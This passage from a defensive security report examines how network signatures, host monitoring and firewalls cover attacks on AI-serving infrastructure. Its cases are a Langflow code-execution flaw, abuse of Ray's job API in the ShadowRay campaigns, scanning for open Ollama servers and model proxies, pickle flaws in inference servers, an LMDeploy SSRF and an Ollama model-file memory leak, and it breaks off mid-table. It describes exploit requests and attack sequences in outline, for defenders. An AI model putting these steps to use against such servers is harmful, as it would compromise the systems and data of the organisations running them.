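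The six addresses may belong to only two groups, because Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind the four that scanned, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server. The 20 hours is an upper limit on the time to the first attack, because the honeypots weren't running when the advisory came out and would have missed anyone who attacked real servers first.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* and other reports repeated Sysdig's claim that no public exploit code existed when the attacks began. The Infosecurity Magazine article says that attackers worked only from the advisory's description. It is safer to claim only that GitHub had no repository with an exploit, because GCVE's copy of the advisory includes a complete demonstration request. That copy was last changed on 26 March, so the request may or may not have been there on the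 17th. This makes little difference for signatures, because the description alone named the path and the mechanism, which gave rule writers the same starting material as the attackers at the same time.

The US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw on 20 March, about 37 hours after the first recorded attempt to exploit it, so a team that waited for the listing would have started late. According to 1898 & Co.'s *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Langflow AI Platform*, CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to deal with it.

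Such speed is no longer unusual. The median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, according to the Zero Day Clock, a project cited by Sysdig that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to the security company Rapid7, the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days to five over the past year. The two measures aren't comparable, since CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks, but both fell.

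### When the rules arrived

Three vendors give dates for their rules.

| Vendor | Rule | Release date in 2026 | Days after the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | CPAI-2026-1982 | 23 March | 6 |
| Cisco Talos | 1:66203 for Snort 2; 1:301463 for Snort 3 | 2 April | 16 |
| Trend Micro | 1012551 | 12 May | 56 |

Each of these seems to be the security product's first rule for the flaw. Check Point's *Langflow Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-33017)* (2026) gives the same date for publication and last update. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-04-02* (2026), from the Cisco group that writes Snort rules, lists both of its entries as new. Trend Micro's *Rule Update 26-020 (May 12, 2026)* (2026) marks revised rules with an asterisk, but the Langflow rule has none.

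Trend Micro's earlier updates are consistent with this. *Rule Update 26-011 (March 17, 2026)* (2026), released the day of the advisory, has no Langflow rule, and neither does *Rule Update 26-013 (March 31, 2026)* (2026). The March 31 update does include rule 1012550, the number just before the Langflow rule's. If Trend Micro assigns numbers when work on a rule begins, its engineers may have started the Langflow rule around the end of March and spent six weeks writing and testing it. Trend Micro also sells TippingPoint, a separate network IPS with its own filters, so the 56-day delay may not apply to TippingPoint customers.

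SonicWall released two signatures, 22070 and 22098, which Vaghela lists without dates. The second has the same name as the first with a "2" added, perhaps because the first missed a variant. Three dated rules are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that customers of different vendors had very different protection against the same flaw. Trend Micro's rule came more than a month after CISA's deadline.

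Every attack in Sysdig's 48-hour record happened before any of the three rules was available, so the first factor in the coverage calculation was zero for customers who relied on them.

The dates also show only when a rule became available. A Check Point customer had to download the latest IPS update, check the new protection's settings and install the policy on every gateway. An organisation that does this weekly could add several days to the six-day delay.

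### The Snort 2 rule that ships disabled

Cisco Talos classes its Snort 2 rule as a policy rule, describes a match as a "potential" attempt at command execution, and ships the rule disabled. Policy rules cover traffic that an organisation may want to forbid whether or not it is malicious. The category and the word "potential" suggest that the rule matches use of the endpoint, or of its `data` field, and can't reliably distinguish an attacker from a visitor to a shared chatbot. That would explain why Cisco Talos leaves it off by default.

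A rule's category alone doesn't determine whether it is enabled by default. Cisco Talos enabled eight of the ten new Snort 2 rules in that release, and two of those eight were also policy rules for one of Cisco's own products.

The Snort 3 list has no rule 1:66203, and 1:301463 appears to take its place. The Snort 3 entry drops "potential" from the name and is in the category for attacks on web applications. Its pattern may be stricter, but the list gives neither patterns nor default states, so we can't check this or tell whether the rule was enabled when it was released. Neither entry lists a CVE, but both very probably address CVE-2026-33017, because their names refer to Langflow's "Public Flow", the feature that flaw affects, and the release came 16 days after the advisory.

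Other Langflow rules have different defaults. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-11-20* (2025) lists the Snort 2 rule for the older code validator as enabled, while *Talos Rules 2026-05-28* (2026) includes a new rule for Langflow's token refresh endpoint that is disabled. An operator who kept the defaults would have had an active rule for the 2025 flaw but none for its successor, on day 16 or later, until someone changed the setting.

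A disabled rule is worse in one respect than Fortinet's 2025 rule in pass mode, because it doesn't log matches. The operator therefore has no evidence for deciding whether to enable it, and may not know they have that decision to make.

### Rules that could fire before a specific one exists

Some of the attackers' actions were not specific to Langflow. A sensor could have matched these on 18 March with rules written for other attacks, if the operator had enabled those rules.

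| What Sysdig recorded | Generic rule that could match | State of the attack at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a scanner's name in a cookie | Known scanner markers | The code has not run, and an IPS can drop the request |
| The server contacts a callback service | Lookups of known callback domains | The code has run, but the scanner may get no confirmation |
| The server fetches a script and runs it | Script downloads by command-line tools | The code has run, but the second program may not arrive |
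| The server sends data to an attacker's machine | Connections to addresses on a blocklist | The attacker has already collected the secrets |

The last three rules need a sensor on outgoing traffic. Sysdig lists the attackers' callback, download and collection addresses as plain HTTP, so such a sensor wouldn't have needed to decrypt anything.

Callback domains are probably the most useful of these. Each scan used a new subdomain, but the subdomains all belonged to a few parent domains that security teams already knew, so rules for the parents would have matched them all. Emerging Threats' *Ruleset Update Summary* (2026), dated 18 March, includes a pair of such rules for a proxy service's domain, one matching the DNS lookup and the other matching the server name in the TLS handshake. Emerging Threats files the pair as informational because contact with the domain isn't proof of an attack.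 The same caution applies to callback services, because an organisation's own testers also use them.

These rules depend on the attackers' habits. For example, exploiting the flaw doesn't require the scanner cookie, and the second group didn't send it. A generic rule against Python in incoming requests would depend less on habit, but on a Langflow server it would match a good deal of ordinary traffic.

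Other flaws suit generic rules better. CrowdSec describes a Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, that lets an outsider request a file outside the intended folder and read the key the server uses to sign login tokens. IPS vendors have long had general rules for this technique, known as path traversal.

### Behavioural detection on the host

Sysdig concludes from its honeypots that when attacks begin within hours, the primary defence has to become runtime detection, which monitors what programs do on the server itself. Sysdig sells runtime detection, so its ranking warrants some suspicion, though the mechanism is sound.

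A small program on the server, such as the open-source tool Falco, compares system calls with rules about behaviour. System calls are the requests that software makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Sysdig matches what the attackers did to four rules that its product already had. They cover an untrusted program reading a sensitive file, a lookup of a domain that belongs to an attack tool, a download that goes straight into a command shell, and a connection to a known control server. None of these rules is specific to Langflow. Network encryption doesn't interfere with the monitoring, because it happens after the server has decrypted the request.

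So host detection avoids the first condition of coverage, or most of it, and the third. It is still weaker than the sales case suggests. The rules fire after the attacker's code starts running, and Sysdig doesn't report how quickly an alert would have reached anyone or whether a response could have prevented the theft. An attacker needs only seconds to copy a cloud key. The rules for attack domains and control servers also depend on lists that somebody has to maintain, so they are signatures of a kind, though not for this CVE.

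Host monitoring may also raise false alarms, because some of the Python that Langflow users write starts programs and opens connections for legitimate reasons. Sysdig gives no false positive rate for a Langflow server in normal use. Wazuh, which also makes host monitoring software, published detection specifically for CVE-2026-33017, so at least one vendor thought a rule for that flaw was worth having.

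### The case for signatures as temporary patches

Security vendors use the term "virtual patch" for a rule that blocks attacks on unpatched software. The operator can install it without changing the server, which avoids the testing and downtime that an upgrade may need. Unlike a host alert, it also stops the request before any code runs.

The sooner a signature ships, the longer it protects systems that have not yet been patched. Sysdig puts the median time for an organisation to deploy a patch at about 20 days. Counting from the advisory, Check Point's rule would have protected a typical customer for the last 14 of those days. The Snort rule would have protected an operator who enabled it for the last four, and Trend Micro's rule would have arrived five weeks after the typical upgrade.

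That comparison slightly understates the value of the signatures, because it assumes a patch was available on the first day. Check Point's customers had a rule by 26 March. On that date the advisory data in GCVE still listed no fixed release, and BeyondMachines told readers to move to 1.9.0.dev8, a development build that many organisations would hesitate to put into production.

A network rule also protects servers missing from the company's inventory. Sysdig notes that data science teams often install Langflow outside the usual security review and may not patch on the same schedule as other teams. Those servers are the least likely to have a monitoring agent, but they may well sit behind the company's IPS.

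Late rules can still be useful, because some attackers come after the first week. For CVE-2026-33497, CrowdSec recorded negligible activity until 25 August 2026, then a peak of 127 signals from 72 sources on 28 August. The CVE number is close to the March flaw's, which suggests that the two flaws date from about the same time. If so, even a rule that took 56 days would have been ready months before the peak.

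Fixes can also be incomplete. In June, GitHub published CVE-2026-48519, which again let the caller of a public workflow supply Python through the same endpoint, in versions up to 1.9.1. Its description is so similar to that of the March flaw that it may be an independent report of the same mistake. IBM describes another flaw there, CVE-2026-13448. By then, Langflow had a function meant to reject public workflows that could run code, but its list of things to reject was incomplete.

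A rule that blocked every outside request to the path would have covered all three flaws. A narrower rule that looked for dangerous Python would have had the same difficulty as Langflow's own check, with less information. Langflow's developers had the source code and the fully parsed request and still missed some ways to run code.

The advisory included the endpoint's path from the start, so operators could use the broad version without a vendor's help. Sysdig recommends restricting access to the endpoint or turning off public workflows. Anyone with no public workflows could have blocked the endpoint on the evening of 17 March and lost nothing. Operators who ran Langflow for its public chatbots had a harder choice, since the same rule would have taken the chatbots offline.

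## Attacks on Ray and Ollama that use ordinary functions

Langflow's developers treated both flaws as mistakes and released fixes, because they never meant their server to run code for strangers. Ray's developers viewed a similar report differently, because Ray is designed to run code that arrives over the network. It is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models that don't fit on one. An attacker who can reach Ray's job interface can run code without exploiting a bug.

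### How Ray takes a job

A Ray cluster is a group of machines, or nodes. One of them, the head node, runs a web dashboard, on port 8265 by default, and an interface called the Jobs API. To start a job, a user sends a POST request to `/api/jobs/` with a JSON body whose `entrypoint` field holds a shell command. Ray's reference page uses `echo hello` as its example, though a real job would more often start a Python script. Ray's overview recommends the Jobs API for running jobs, and clients outside the cluster may use it.

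Ray's *Security* warns that anybody who can reach these ports can run any code on the cluster. Ray runs code that installs a rootkit (malware that hides itself) the same way it runs a model-tuning experiment. Open-source Ray had no built-in login until November 2025.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login, which Anyscale declined to call a vulnerability or a bug.

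Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray provides remote code execution as a service. Anyone who can send requests to the dashboard can already use it to run any command, so an attacker gains no privileges beyond those Ray is designed to give. The security boundary therefore has to be outside the cluster, in the firewall or private network that controls who can reach it. Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared users would trust it and neglect the network, though it promised one in a later release as an extra layer.

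In Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox argued that vulnerable servers are easy to find and that an attacker needs only access to the ports and some basic Python. Oligo Security, which sells monitoring for running applications, added that Ray's own Kubernetes deployment guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on all network interfaces, so a user who followed it could end up outside the trusted network that the security page assumed. Oligo also found that many vulnerability scanners ignore a CVE marked as disputed, and that Google's OSV database didn't list this one. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

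The two sides agree on what a request to the Jobs API can do but disagree about who should keep strangers away from it. Anyscale's technical point is sound, but its policy depended on operators reading and following the security page, and many didn't.

Anyscale has since moved most of the way towards its critics' position. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described a "missing layer" in Ray's security and announced a shared secret, or token, that clients must send with every request. Ray 2.52.0 included token authentication but left it off by default, and VulnCheck recorded that default as a separate vulnerability with a score of 9.3. According to Ray's token guide, tokens are on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61.

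Every job submission can trigger this flaw, so a signature for it would match all of the product's normal use.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024, Oligo disclosed a campaign exploiting the flaw and named both ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, and the earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before the CVE existed. Attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' graphics processors (GPUs) and could read any data there, including database passwords, private keys and tokens for OpenAI accounts.

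Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts that month. Both figures may be right, because a cluster can have many machines but only its head node runs the job server.

In November 2025 two Oligo researchers reported a new campaign by different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, traced it through these steps:

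1. The attackers sent jobs to Ray dashboards across the internet. Each job made the server contact a callback service.
2. They sent further jobs to the servers that had responded, to find out how many processors and GPUs each cluster had.
3. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every node.
4. The program mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processing power, to avoid attention, and killed rival miners.
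5. Compromised clusters sent the first job to other Ray dashboards, so victims found new victims.

The researchers wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers had access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets.

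Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They say some of these servers are honeypots and a portion are vulnerable or compromised, but they don't say how large that portion is.

Signatures could have matched some of this traffic. The jobs downloaded scripts from a named GitLab account, the miners connected to known mining pools, and the callbacks went to subdomains of oast.fun, which the 2023 attackers had also used. A rule for that parent domain would have covered both campaigns. The download address changed more often. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Check Point's rule for the second Langflow flaw took six days, which was fast for a vendor. A rule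 for the GitLab address that took as long would have been out of date when it arrived.

### Exposed Ollama servers and model proxies

Some attackers only want to use the model. Ollama is a free program for running open models on your own machine. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, as TechInformed explains, but an operator can open it to the network by changing one setting. Ollama has no built-in login, so if it is exposed to the internet, strangers can send prompts to the model.

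SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found about 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Far fewer are online at any one time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 in a single day in September 2025, which is consistent with SentinelLABS's finding that a core of 23,000 hosts accounts for most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts had tool calling set up, so a stranger's prompt could, depending on the tools, run code or reach other systems as well as use up processor time.

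Leaving a model proxy open can be more expensive. Companies use proxies to route prompts from many applications to commercial models, and the provider bills usage to the API key that the proxy holds. If the proxy accepts requests from anyone, strangers can use the paid models at the company's expense, and their requests look like the company's own traffic to the provider.

Attackers can also steal API keys, such as the OpenAI tokens on the ShadowRay clusters, and use them to send prompts to the provider from their own machines. That traffic never crosses the victim's network, so no IPS there can inspect it.

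### What GreyNoise's honeypots recorded

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, has the best data on the search for exposed models. Its decoy Ollama servers recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise calls them all attack sessions, which is reasonable because a decoy has no legitimate users. A working server does have legitimate users, so a sensor in front of it has to distinguish their sessions from attacks.

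GreyNoise found two campaigns in the data. One tried to make servers connect to addresses the attackers controlled, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. Its traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, but doubts they were staying within the usual limits because of the campaign's scale.

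The other campaign was much larger. From 28 December, two addresses generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days, 88% of the whole collection. They tried more than 73 model endpoints, in the request formats of both OpenAI and Google, and asked for models from every major family. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models. The prompts were harmless:

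| What the scanners sent | Times recorded |
|---|---:|
| A greeting, "hi" | 32,716 |
| A question about how many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same question, followed by questions about today's date and the model's name | 17,979 |
| An empty prompt | 8,073 |
| A question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

Any sensible reply confirms that a model is available without a login. The longer questions probably helped identify the model, since some models output their name when prompted and older ones often miscounted the letters in "strawberry". The counts total more than the number of sessions, so some sessions probably included several prompts.

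Didier Stevens, who works on incidents for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found the question about the states in his honeypot logs. In *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026), he concludes that the senders wanted to find open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Researchers interviewed by IT Brew (2026) also suggest that stealing computing power is a motive, and add that attackers might extract restricted information.

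GreyNoise attributes the larger campaign to a professional attacker building a target list, because both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities. That history supports the attribution but doesn't prove it, since addresses can be reassigned and the earlier attempts may have come from someone else. GreyNoise also doesn't report what anyone did with the results.

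### Identical requests

The most common prompt in the table is also how many people start a conversation with a chatbot. The same overlap exists for Ray, and the example in its documentation shows how it comes about. Shortened to its essentials, the request is:

```
POST /api/jobs/
{"entrypoint": "echo hello"}
```

A new employee might send this request to check that the cluster works, and an attacker might send it to check that the cluster is open. The attacker can find the path and field names in the public documentation and can match the headers by using Ray's free client, which builds the HTTP request. On a cluster without tokens, the request contains no secret that only the employee would know. If both choose the same command, the two requests can be identical byte for byte.

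A signature inspects only the bytes of a request, so if an attacker sends the same request as a legitimate user, the rule must block both or neither. A longer pattern, a better regular expression or a learned detector that scores only the request would have the same limitation, because the request doesn't show whether the sender has permission to make it.

The rule can reliably detect that somebody has submitted a job or queried a model. It could do well on the four conditions of coverage, because the path is public, Ray and Ollama traffic is often unencrypted, and the pattern matches every attack through that path. But the pattern also matches every legitimate use. If a cluster receives 1,000 job submissions a week and two come from an attacker, a blocking rule stops the 998 legitimate jobs along with the two attacks.

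Most real attacks aren't identical to legitimate requests, as the download addresses in the ShadowRay jobs show. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes attackers who put a web address where Ollama expects a model's name and include an option that turns off security checks. Zenity says this combination shouldn't occur in legitimate downloads, so a rule can match it. But a person who only wants free answers from somebody else's model has no reason to send anything unusual. GreyNoise suggests watching for the scanner's question about the states. Such a rule would have caught this scanner, with an occasional false alarm, but it would miss one that asked a different question.

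### Controls that use more than the request

A network defense can still use information that isn't in the request, above all where the request came from. The simplest control is a firewall that lets only the company's own addresses or VPN reach Ray and Ollama. Ray's developers have always asked for this, and it would have stopped every attack described above that came from the internet.

It fails if the attacker is already inside, or if an operator wrongly believes the port is closed. After the first ShadowRay report, Anyscale released a tool that tests for open ports, but warned that a clean result is no guarantee because a firewall may map a different outside port to the cluster.

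A permitted machine can also send a request that its user never intended. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes how a malicious web page could send commands to Ray through a developer's browser. Ray had tried to protect local copies from web pages by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header, which names the client software, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers do. This check was in effect a signature, and scripts in Firefox and Safari could evade it by changing the header. If the page also made the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray server as the same site, it could run commands on the developer's machine. No network sensor could inspect the request, because it went from the browser to a program on the same computer. Ray fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and CISA listed it as exploited in August 2026.

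When users must authenticate with a token, their requests contain something an outsider doesn't have. As with Langflow, the server or an authenticating proxy has to check the token, because an IPS can't. According to Ray's own guide, all users of a cluster share one token, which never expires and crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. An attacker who steals the token can send exactly what a legitimate user sends.

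An IPS can also block outside access to a function, for example by dropping any POST to `/api/jobs/` from `$EXTERNAL_NET`. Like the Langflow policy rule that Cisco Talos ships disabled, this rule doesn't distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones, so the operator has to know whether anyone outside needs the function. This approach is more precise than closing a port. On an Ollama server with remote users, a similar rule could block requests to download models and still let prompts through, though strangers could still use the model. On Ray, a rule for one path leaves other ways in, such as the Ray Client, which also runs arbitrary code and uses a separate port.

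Rate limits restrict how much a stranger can use an open model. They do little to protect Ray, where one job can be enough to take over a cluster, and they may also miss slow scanning. GreyNoise's two scanners averaged about 2.5 sessions a minute each across all the decoys, so any single server may have received far fewer. The number of different models that one source requests is a better sign of scanning, because an ordinary application uses a few and these scanners tried more than 73. But an attacker can divide the list among many addresses, and a company's own gateway may request many models on behalf of its users.

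A list of known bad addresses could have blocked all 80,469 sessions of the larger campaign with two entries, and GreyNoise had seen both addresses attack other systems. The smaller campaign would have needed 62 entries. One of the three addresses in Zenity's study was an exit from the Tor anonymity network, which many unrelated people share. ShadowRay is even harder to block this way, because each newly compromised cluster attacks others from a legitimate company's address.

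## Payloads in serialized objects, fetched URLs and model files

The Langflow and Ray exploits were text in the body of a web request, where a sensor that decodes HTTP can search for them. An attacker can also send an AI server a serialized Python object over a connection that doesn't use HTTP, a URL that the server then fetches, or a model file with a false number in its header. Researchers have found flaws that allow each of these attacks in inference servers, which load a model and use it to answer requests.

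### Pickle and the ShadowMQ flaws

A large model often runs across several processes or machines that exchange requests and results. Python programs can do this with pickle, a standard module that turns almost any Python object into bytes (serialization) and rebuilds the object at the other end (deserialization). The bytes are in effect a small program. Most of its instructions insert a number or text, but one looks up a function or class by name and another calls it. Pickle needs both because Python can rebuild some objects, such as dates, only by calling their class.

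An attacker can use the same two instructions to look up a function that starts another program and call that function with a command. Python makes the call while loading the object, so the command has already run by the time the receiver can inspect the result. Loading a pickle is therefore safe only if nobody untrusted can send one.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how several inference servers came to break this condition. In 2024 Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications built on its Llama models, received objects with `recv_pyobj()`. This function, from the Python library for the messaging system ZeroMQ, passes each incoming message straight to pickle. Llama Stack used it on a network socket that required no login, so anyone who could connect could run code.

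Oligo then found nearly identical code in five more projects. Developers had copied files between projects with few changes, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for their server.

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON, which holds only data |
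| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None given | No fix |

The last two rows matter for signatures because vendors tend to organise rules by CVE. Rule writers may never consider a flaw without one, even if its discoverers have described it publicly. Severity scores can also mislead vendors. The Hacker News (2025) gives two for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, and a vendor that used the lower one might well have prioritised other rules.

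### Matching ZeroMQ and pickle

It is unclear whether any major IPS decodes ZeroMQ or any vendor has a rule for the ShadowMQ flaws. A sensor without a ZeroMQ decoder can still search the reassembled TCP stream for byte patterns, but it can't tell where one message ends and the next begins.

The most promising pattern is in the ZeroMQ handshake, which always contains the same recognisable bytes. Oligo Security searched the internet for these bytes and found thousands of exposed, unencrypted sockets, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. An IPS could use the same bytes to drop any ZeroMQ connection from outside. The handshake finishes before any messages are exchanged, so the rule would end the connection before a pickle arrived.

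Such a rule would cover all six projects, including the two without a CVE, because the projects copied the network behaviour along with the flaw. It would also work on any port, which helps because ZeroMQ has no standard port for a firewall to block. The rule wouldn't distinguish an attack from ordinary use, but few organisations have a good reason to let their inference workers accept messages from the public internet.

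A narrower rule could search the pickle for the names of functions that start programs. To run a command, the pickle has to identify a function, normally by a name that appears in the stream as text. The trade-off is the same as for Langflow, because legitimate pickles also contain names of classes and functions. The receiving program can keep a short list of the names it expects and refuse the rest, but a sensor in front of many programs has no such list.

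In NVIDIA's fix, the sender computes an authentication code from the message and a secret key. Before unpickling the message, the receiver checks the code and rejects the message if the code is wrong. A sensor without the key can't make this check, just as it can't check a Ray token.

### Traffic between machines in a cluster

A sensor at the edge of the network is in position to stop a pickle from the internet. But the sockets are meant to connect parts of one system, and most of that traffic never reaches the edge. Two machines on the same switch or cloud subnet normally exchange packets directly. Two containers on one machine use a virtual network inside it, and two processes on the same machine may not use a network at all.

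An attacker who has taken over one node, perhaps through an open Ray dashboard, could therefore send pickles to neighbouring nodes without passing through the company's IPS. The security company Aviatrix says the vLLM flaw allows code execution in multi-node deployments and the TensorRT-LLM flaw lets local attackers run code. If the TensorRT-LLM attacker is already on the machine, a network sensor has no traffic to inspect, so the third condition of coverage, readable traffic, is not met however good the rule is.

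Operators can make some of this traffic visible to inspection tools. A switch can copy it to an IDS, but the IDS can't drop the original message. Operators can also put the nodes in separate network segments and route everything between them through an IPS. Few are likely to do this, because it delays every exchange in software whose developers copied each other's code largely for speed. Oligo recommends authenticating ZeroMQ connections and binding the sockets to specific network interfaces instead of all of them, which removes the outside route.

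Aviatrix lists no public exploit for the Meta, vLLM or NVIDIA flaws, though Oligo's videos show code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max. Without a public exploit, a vendor has less reason to write a rule and nothing ready-made to test it on.

### An image address that points inwards

LMDeploy is a toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for serving text models and models that also accept images. It imitates OpenAI's interface, in which a user can supply an image by giving its address. The relevant part of a normal request looks like this:

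```
POST /v1/chat/completions
{"type": "image_url",
 "image_url": {"url": "https://example.com/cat.jpg"}}
```

LMDeploy then downloads the image itself. In versions before 0.12.3, the function that did this fetched any address without checking whether it was internal, according to GitHub's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory. The Hacker News (2026) credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with discovering the flaw, CVE-2026-33626.

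NIST classes it as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. Because the request comes from the server itself, it can reach services that a firewall hides from the internet and that often accept any request from the same machine. The most valuable target is usually the cloud provider's metadata service, which programs on a rented machine contact at a fixed internal address to get temporary credentials for the customer's storage and other resources.

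Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records an attack on a decoy LMDeploy server on 22 April. In about eight minutes one address in Hong Kong sent ten requests. Six told the server to fetch something, and none of the six was an image:

| What the attacker asked the server to fetch | Where the fetch would go | Would a network sensor on the way out see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials from Amazon's metadata service | To the cloud host that runs the machine | Normally no |
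| The default ports of two databases, Redis and MySQL | Nowhere outside the machine | No |
| Two web ports on the server itself | Nowhere outside the machine | No |
| A subdomain of a public callback service | To the internet | Yes |

The requests to the database and web ports were a port scan. Even when the server couldn't parse the reply, the error showed whether something was listening. Of the other four requests, two collected information about the server's interface and one was an ordinary prompt to a second model. The last went to an administrative function that closes the ZeroMQ link between two machines in an LMDeploy cluster. The function required no login by default. The attacker sent it an empty body, but closing a link would have required the identifier of a live machine.

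### Inbound and egress rules for SSRF

The attack request has the same structure as a customer's request, but unlike the Ray jobs in the last section, it doesn't have to be identical to one. An outside user has no reason to request an image from the server's loopback address, which a machine uses to refer to itself. An inbound rule could match the chat path together with an image address in the loopback, link-local or private ranges, which aren't routed on the public internet. The metadata service is in the link-local range. This rule would have matched five of the six fetches and should cause very few false alarms.

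It would not be a full vulnerability signature, because the address in the request isn't always the one the server ends up contacting. A hostname can resolve to an internal address, and the sensor would have to look it up at the same moment as the server and get the same answer. Redirects cause the same problem, and LMDeploy's own fix didn't handle them. OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), published in July, describes a later flaw in versions up to 0.14.0, in which the server checked the address in the request but didn't check again when that address redirected it to an internal one. The attacker's request then contains only an ordinary public address. A sensor on the server's outgoing connections could look for replies from the internet that redirect to a private address, provided the connection is unencrypted.

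Egress rules would have stopped only part of this attack. Sysdig recommends limiting outbound connections from inference servers to model storage and logging, which would have blocked the callback. It would not have stopped the loopback requests, which never leave the machine, and a firewall at the network's edge would not normally handle the request for credentials either. If the attacker had named another machine on the company's private network, an internal sensor monitoring that link might have captured the request.

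A cloud setting that requires the second version of Amazon's metadata service protects the credentials better than either rule. In that version, a program must first obtain a session token with an HTTP PUT request. LMDeploy's image loader can only send GET requests, so it can't obtain the token. Sysdig calls this setting the most worthwhile control for flaws of this type. Sysdig also has host rules that detect contact with the metadata service as the request is made, whatever software sends it.

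### Twelve hours and 31 minutes

Sysdig reports 12 hours and 31 minutes between the advisory and the first attempt, counting from 15:04 UTC on 21 April, when GitHub added the advisory to its main, searchable list. Sysdig uses that starting point because hardly anyone monitors individual repositories. LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory in the project's own repository on 18 April, and the US National Vulnerability Database created its record on the evening of the 20th. The delay was about 84 hours counted from the repository advisory and about 30 hours from the database record.

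A rule writer who watches the main list had 12 and a half hours between the flaw's listing there and the attack on the decoy. The company behind Emerging Threats released rule 2068972 for the flaw in its free set on 24 April, three days after that listing and two days after the attack. This was half the time Check Point needed for the second Langflow flaw. The release summary doesn't include the pattern or the default action, so an operator would have to check the rule file to see whether the rule blocks. It is not established whether other vendors have a rule for CVE-2026-33626.

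Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time of the attack. It argues that generative AI is shortening these delays because an attacker can give a language model a detailed advisory and ask for an exploit. That may be true in general, but this attack is weak evidence for it. The advisory named the field and the missing check, and an attacker could write the exploit by hand by changing the address in a documented request.

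A vendor can write this rule quickly for the same reason. The case adds to the Langflow record by showing that a tool's obscurity doesn't delay attacks. LMDeploy has far fewer users than vLLM or Ollama, and it was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws when Sysdig wrote about the case.

### A false size in an Ollama model file

The third route is through the model file. Ollama lets users upload a model file, build a model from it and push the result to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download. In February 2026, researchers at the data security company Cyera reported that an attacker could use these three functions to steal the contents of the Ollama server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, in detail.

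Ollama stores models in the GGUF format. A GGUF file consists mainly of tensors, which are large grids of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A header at the front of the file gives each tensor's shape, and multiplying the dimensions gives the number of values the tensor should contain. A 3 × 3 × 3 tensor, for example, should contain 27 values.

When a user asks Ollama to change a model's numerical precision, it converts the tensors one number at a time. Vulnerable versions took the count of numbers from the file's header and never compared it with the amount of data in the file. If the header declares a million numbers and the file holds only a few, the conversion continues past the end of the data and reads whatever is next in memory. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but the conversion code uses a Go feature that turns this protection off.

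Ollama saves the stolen memory to disk inside the converted model. Most conversions would scramble it, so Cyera chose one that loses no information. The data recovered in its demonstration included other users' prompts, other models' system prompts and the machine's environment variables. Cyera says the flaw can leak the entire memory of the Ollama process, though the demonstration involved only 2 megabytes (a million two-byte numbers).

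The trigger is therefore in the uploaded file, but two more requests have to follow before the attacker gains anything. Cyera sets out the sequence in a shorter advisory, and each step gives a sensor something different to match:

| Request | Effect | What a rule could match |
|---|---|---|
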